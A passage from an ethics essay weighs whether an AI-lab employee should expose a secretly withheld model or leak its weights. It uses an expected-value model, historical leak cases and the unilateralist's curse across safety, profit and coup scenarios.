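Sagar objects that exposure can take away choices too. After a public debate, citizens might decide they want their government to eavesdrop on German leaders, but by then the leak will have warned the Germans. He is right about surveillance, which often works only while the target doesn't know about it. A withheld model works just as well after people hear about it, so revealing its existence removes very few options.

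Exposure doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Benkler describes years in which Congress did nothing to limit the NSA's bulk collection, followed by nineteen reform bills within six months of Snowden's first disclosures. Most bills fail, and a legislature that learns of a secret model may decide to leave it alone. That would disappoint the insider, but the legislators would have decided knowing about the model.

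The other main argument is that an upload makes the weights available to anyone. An insider may have good reasons to distrust her company, but to favour a public release she must also trust, or at least tolerate, everyone else who can afford the chips to run them. She might answer that many holders would keep each other in check. This is plausible for governments, which can threaten to retaliate, but much less so for a hospital facing an anonymous gang. Where attacking is easier than defending, giving both sides the same tool helps the attacker more.

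### When the monopoly itself is the wrong

Imagine everybody already knows one company has a model far better than anyone else's. The company has broken no law. The government is its largest customer and doesn't want to interfere. Every business in the country depends on what the company chooses to sell, and the company is using the model to build an even better one.

A journalist could describe all this accurately without changing any of it. There is no hidden conduct left to expose, and the dependence will last until somebody else has an equally good model. An employee could reasonably think that only releasing the model would help. She could add that the company has already decided on everyone's behalf, and that keeping quiet would help enforce that decision.

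This argument has some historical support. Theodore Hall feared an American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The whole world knew about the bomb after Hiroshima, but that knowledge did not end the monopoly, which lasted until the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

However, leaking a model's weights would not break an AI monopoly the way the leaked bomb design helped break the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union used the design to start an industry that could keep making bombs, but leaked weights would not include the method for making the next model. A monopoly on any particular model also tends to end soon, if the gap of about three months that Raschka measured between downloadable and proprietary models is typical. A company's lead in making models could last much longer, and a single leak would barely reduce it.

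The employee could leak the training methods instead. Only a few large companies and governments could make full use of them, so the technology would be shared among several powerful organizations rather than held by one. That might be an improvement, but it would be far from giving everyone the technology.

A monopoly that everyone knows about also has remedies other than release. In 1956 the telephone company AT&T settled an American antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents, largely without charge. A government could similarly make a lab license its model to competitors or sell access to everyone on equal terms. But this remedy is slow, and the AT&T case took seven years. If a lead of a few months allowed a company to pull permanently ahead, a court would act far too late, and the argument for release would be strongest.

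### A worked example

Suppose a lab secretly uses a model far stronger than any it has announced. An employee wants to end the secret advantage and is choosing between telling a newspaper and posting the weights. Let B be the value of remedying the wrong, q the probability that exposure brings the remedy, and r the probability that release does. The harms to expect are h from exposure and H from release. On average, exposure is worth qB − h and release is worth rB − H, so release is better only if

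(r − q)B > H − h.

With the invented values q = 0.3, r = 0.6, B = 100 and h = 2, the left side is 30, so H must be below 32. Release doubles the chance of a remedy in this example, but it is still the worse choice unless its harm is less than about a third of the remedy's value.

An insider who compares releasing the weights only with staying silent will set the limit on H too high. Silence has a value of zero, so release is better than silence whenever H is below 60. But if H is 45, posting the weights has a net value of 15, while talking to the newspaper has a value of 28.

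She could also expose the model first and release it only if that fails. If release would work in every case where exposure would, and in some others, then with H = 20 this plan is worth 44, compared with 40 for releasing at once and 28 for exposure alone. It beats immediate release because exposure works 30 times in 100, and in those cases she never causes the harm of release. So even someone who calculates that release is better than exposure alone may do better to try exposure first.

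But the company may dismiss her as soon as she talks, before she knows whether exposure has worked. Keeping a copy of the weights at home in the meantime would put everyone at risk from anyone who stole it.

People who disagree about release mostly disagree about these inputs. A supporter might say that regulators are too weak or too friendly with the company for exposure to work, and that release would almost certainly end the company's advantage. With q = 0.05 and r = 0.8, the limit for H rises to 77. A critic might think exposure works half the time and release hardly more often, because the lab will soon have a better model. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.55, the limit falls to 7, so the two sides are far apart even before they consider how dangerous the model is.

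Past cases are only a rough guide to q. The bulk collection of phone records ended two years after Snowden exposed it, while the Vietnam War went on for nearly four years after the Pentagon Papers appeared.

H is the hardest number to estimate because a small chance of disaster can account for most of it. If there is a 1 percent chance that release causes a harm of 5,000, that alone adds 50 to H, which is enough to make exposure the better choice in the original example. Ninety-nine in a hundred such leaks would not cause the disaster, so the apparent harmlessness of the LLaMA leak doesn't show that H is small for a much stronger model. A supporter of release can reply that a small chance can also account for most of B, because even a small chance that one company gains permanent control over everyone else would make ending its monopoly very valuable.

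### Promises, consent and mistakes

The calculation gives no weight to the employee's promise to keep the company's secrets. Delmas argues that a promise can't settle the matter, since a gangster who has promised not to reveal a murder is not morally bound to stay silent. Still, most people think a promise has some moral weight, and it seems to weigh more against releasing technology than against exposing misconduct. A company can fairly ask its staff to protect technology it spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing, but it has a much weaker claim to their silence about its misconduct.

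Adding up benefits and harms also hides who gets which. Breaking a monopoly may benefit businesses that wanted a cheaper model while harming patients whose hospital loses its computers. Walzer thinks that individual conscience may justify refusing to serve in the military but can't justify a decision that affects large numbers of other people. If the company is imposing risks on the public without asking, that is a fair complaint against it, but an employee who hands over the technology doesn't have the public's consent either.

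Finally, the employee has to estimate every number herself, usually without asking colleagues, who might report her. Walzer asks whether a whistleblower is "a good worrier" and contrasts her with officials, who have analysts to reduce their uncertainty and coworkers watching them.

The risk that a leaker is mistaken matters more when many people have the same power. Suppose releasing a model's weights would be a mistake, and each of the 200 employees who can copy them has an independent 1 percent chance of deciding to release them. The chance that at least one does is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). The most confident employee makes the decision for the whole group, however careful the other 199 are, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

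The same calculation applies to exposure, but a mistaken exposure usually does much less harm. Benkler compares leakers to an electric fuse, because officials can't predict whose conscience will move them to leak or when, and that uncertainty keeps officials honest. The system works because society can tolerate some false alarms, but it can't tolerate many mistaken releases of a dangerous model.

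### Three reasons for withholding the same model

The lab's reason for keeping its model secret affects how much a remedy is worth and how well exposure works, but not what the model can do once it is online. So suppose that H is 40, slightly above the limit in the original example, in each of the following cases.

**For safety.** The lab believes the model would help attackers and uses it only to look for flaws in software. The employee objects that nobody outside the lab has checked this judgment. Exposing the lab's conduct could bring about that outside check. Posting the weights would let outsiders test the model, but by then attackers would have it too. Exposure is therefore the better choice, even if release would lead to scrutiny slightly more often.

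A principled insider would go to a regulator first, then to the press if the regulator did nothing. If the company has already announced the model and explained its decision, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, she can argue publicly for wider access instead.

**For profit.** The lab trades shares with the model, or competes against its own customers while selling them a weaker one. The latter may be fraud if the lab has told customers they are buying its best model. Exposure is fairly effective here, because customers can leave, investors can sue and competition authorities can investigate. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the limit for H from 32 to 22.

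The advantage will also shrink as rivals catch up. Release would probably end that advantage sooner, but it would put the public at risk to stop a company from making money. The insider should clearly choose exposure.

Suppose the lab's leaders plan to use the model to take control of the government. Stopping them might be worth 1,000 instead of 100. With the original probabilities, release is then better as long as H is below 302, and H is 40. In a case this extreme, an insider could appeal to Delmas on tyranny or Walzer on massacres.

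But the original probabilities look wrong for a coup. Plotters depend on surprise. If a newspaper publishes their plan, the police can arrest them, officials can cut off power to the data centre and the lab's staff can refuse to help. Posting the weights makes none of this possible, and it gives the same tool to anyone else with similar ambitions. If exposure works 60 percent of the time, as release does, release no longer has an advantage.

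The insider may also have misread an angry email or an ambitious business plan. If there is only a 5 percent chance that the plot is real, the expected value of stopping it falls from 1,000 to 50, and the limit for H drops to 17. If that chance is above about 13 percent, the calculation with the original probabilities once more favours posting the weights. That is an alarmingly low threshold for an irreversible act, and a good reason not to rely on the calculation alone. Another advantage of exposure is that other people can examine her evidence and tell her if she is mistaken.

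The hardest case is one in which the government is part of the plot, or the police take orders from the plotters. A principled insider who exposed the plot might then achieve nothing except her own arrest. She could justify handing over the model's weights if she had strong evidence and the recipients needed the model to defend themselves, but she should still choose those recipients carefully. Giving the weights to a testing institute in an allied democracy, on guarded computers, would help people resist without making the model available to every criminal who can rent chips. A public upload would be defensible only if she could reach no such recipient and the takeover depended on nobody else having the model.

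Hall would not have met this standard, since he had no evidence of a plot.
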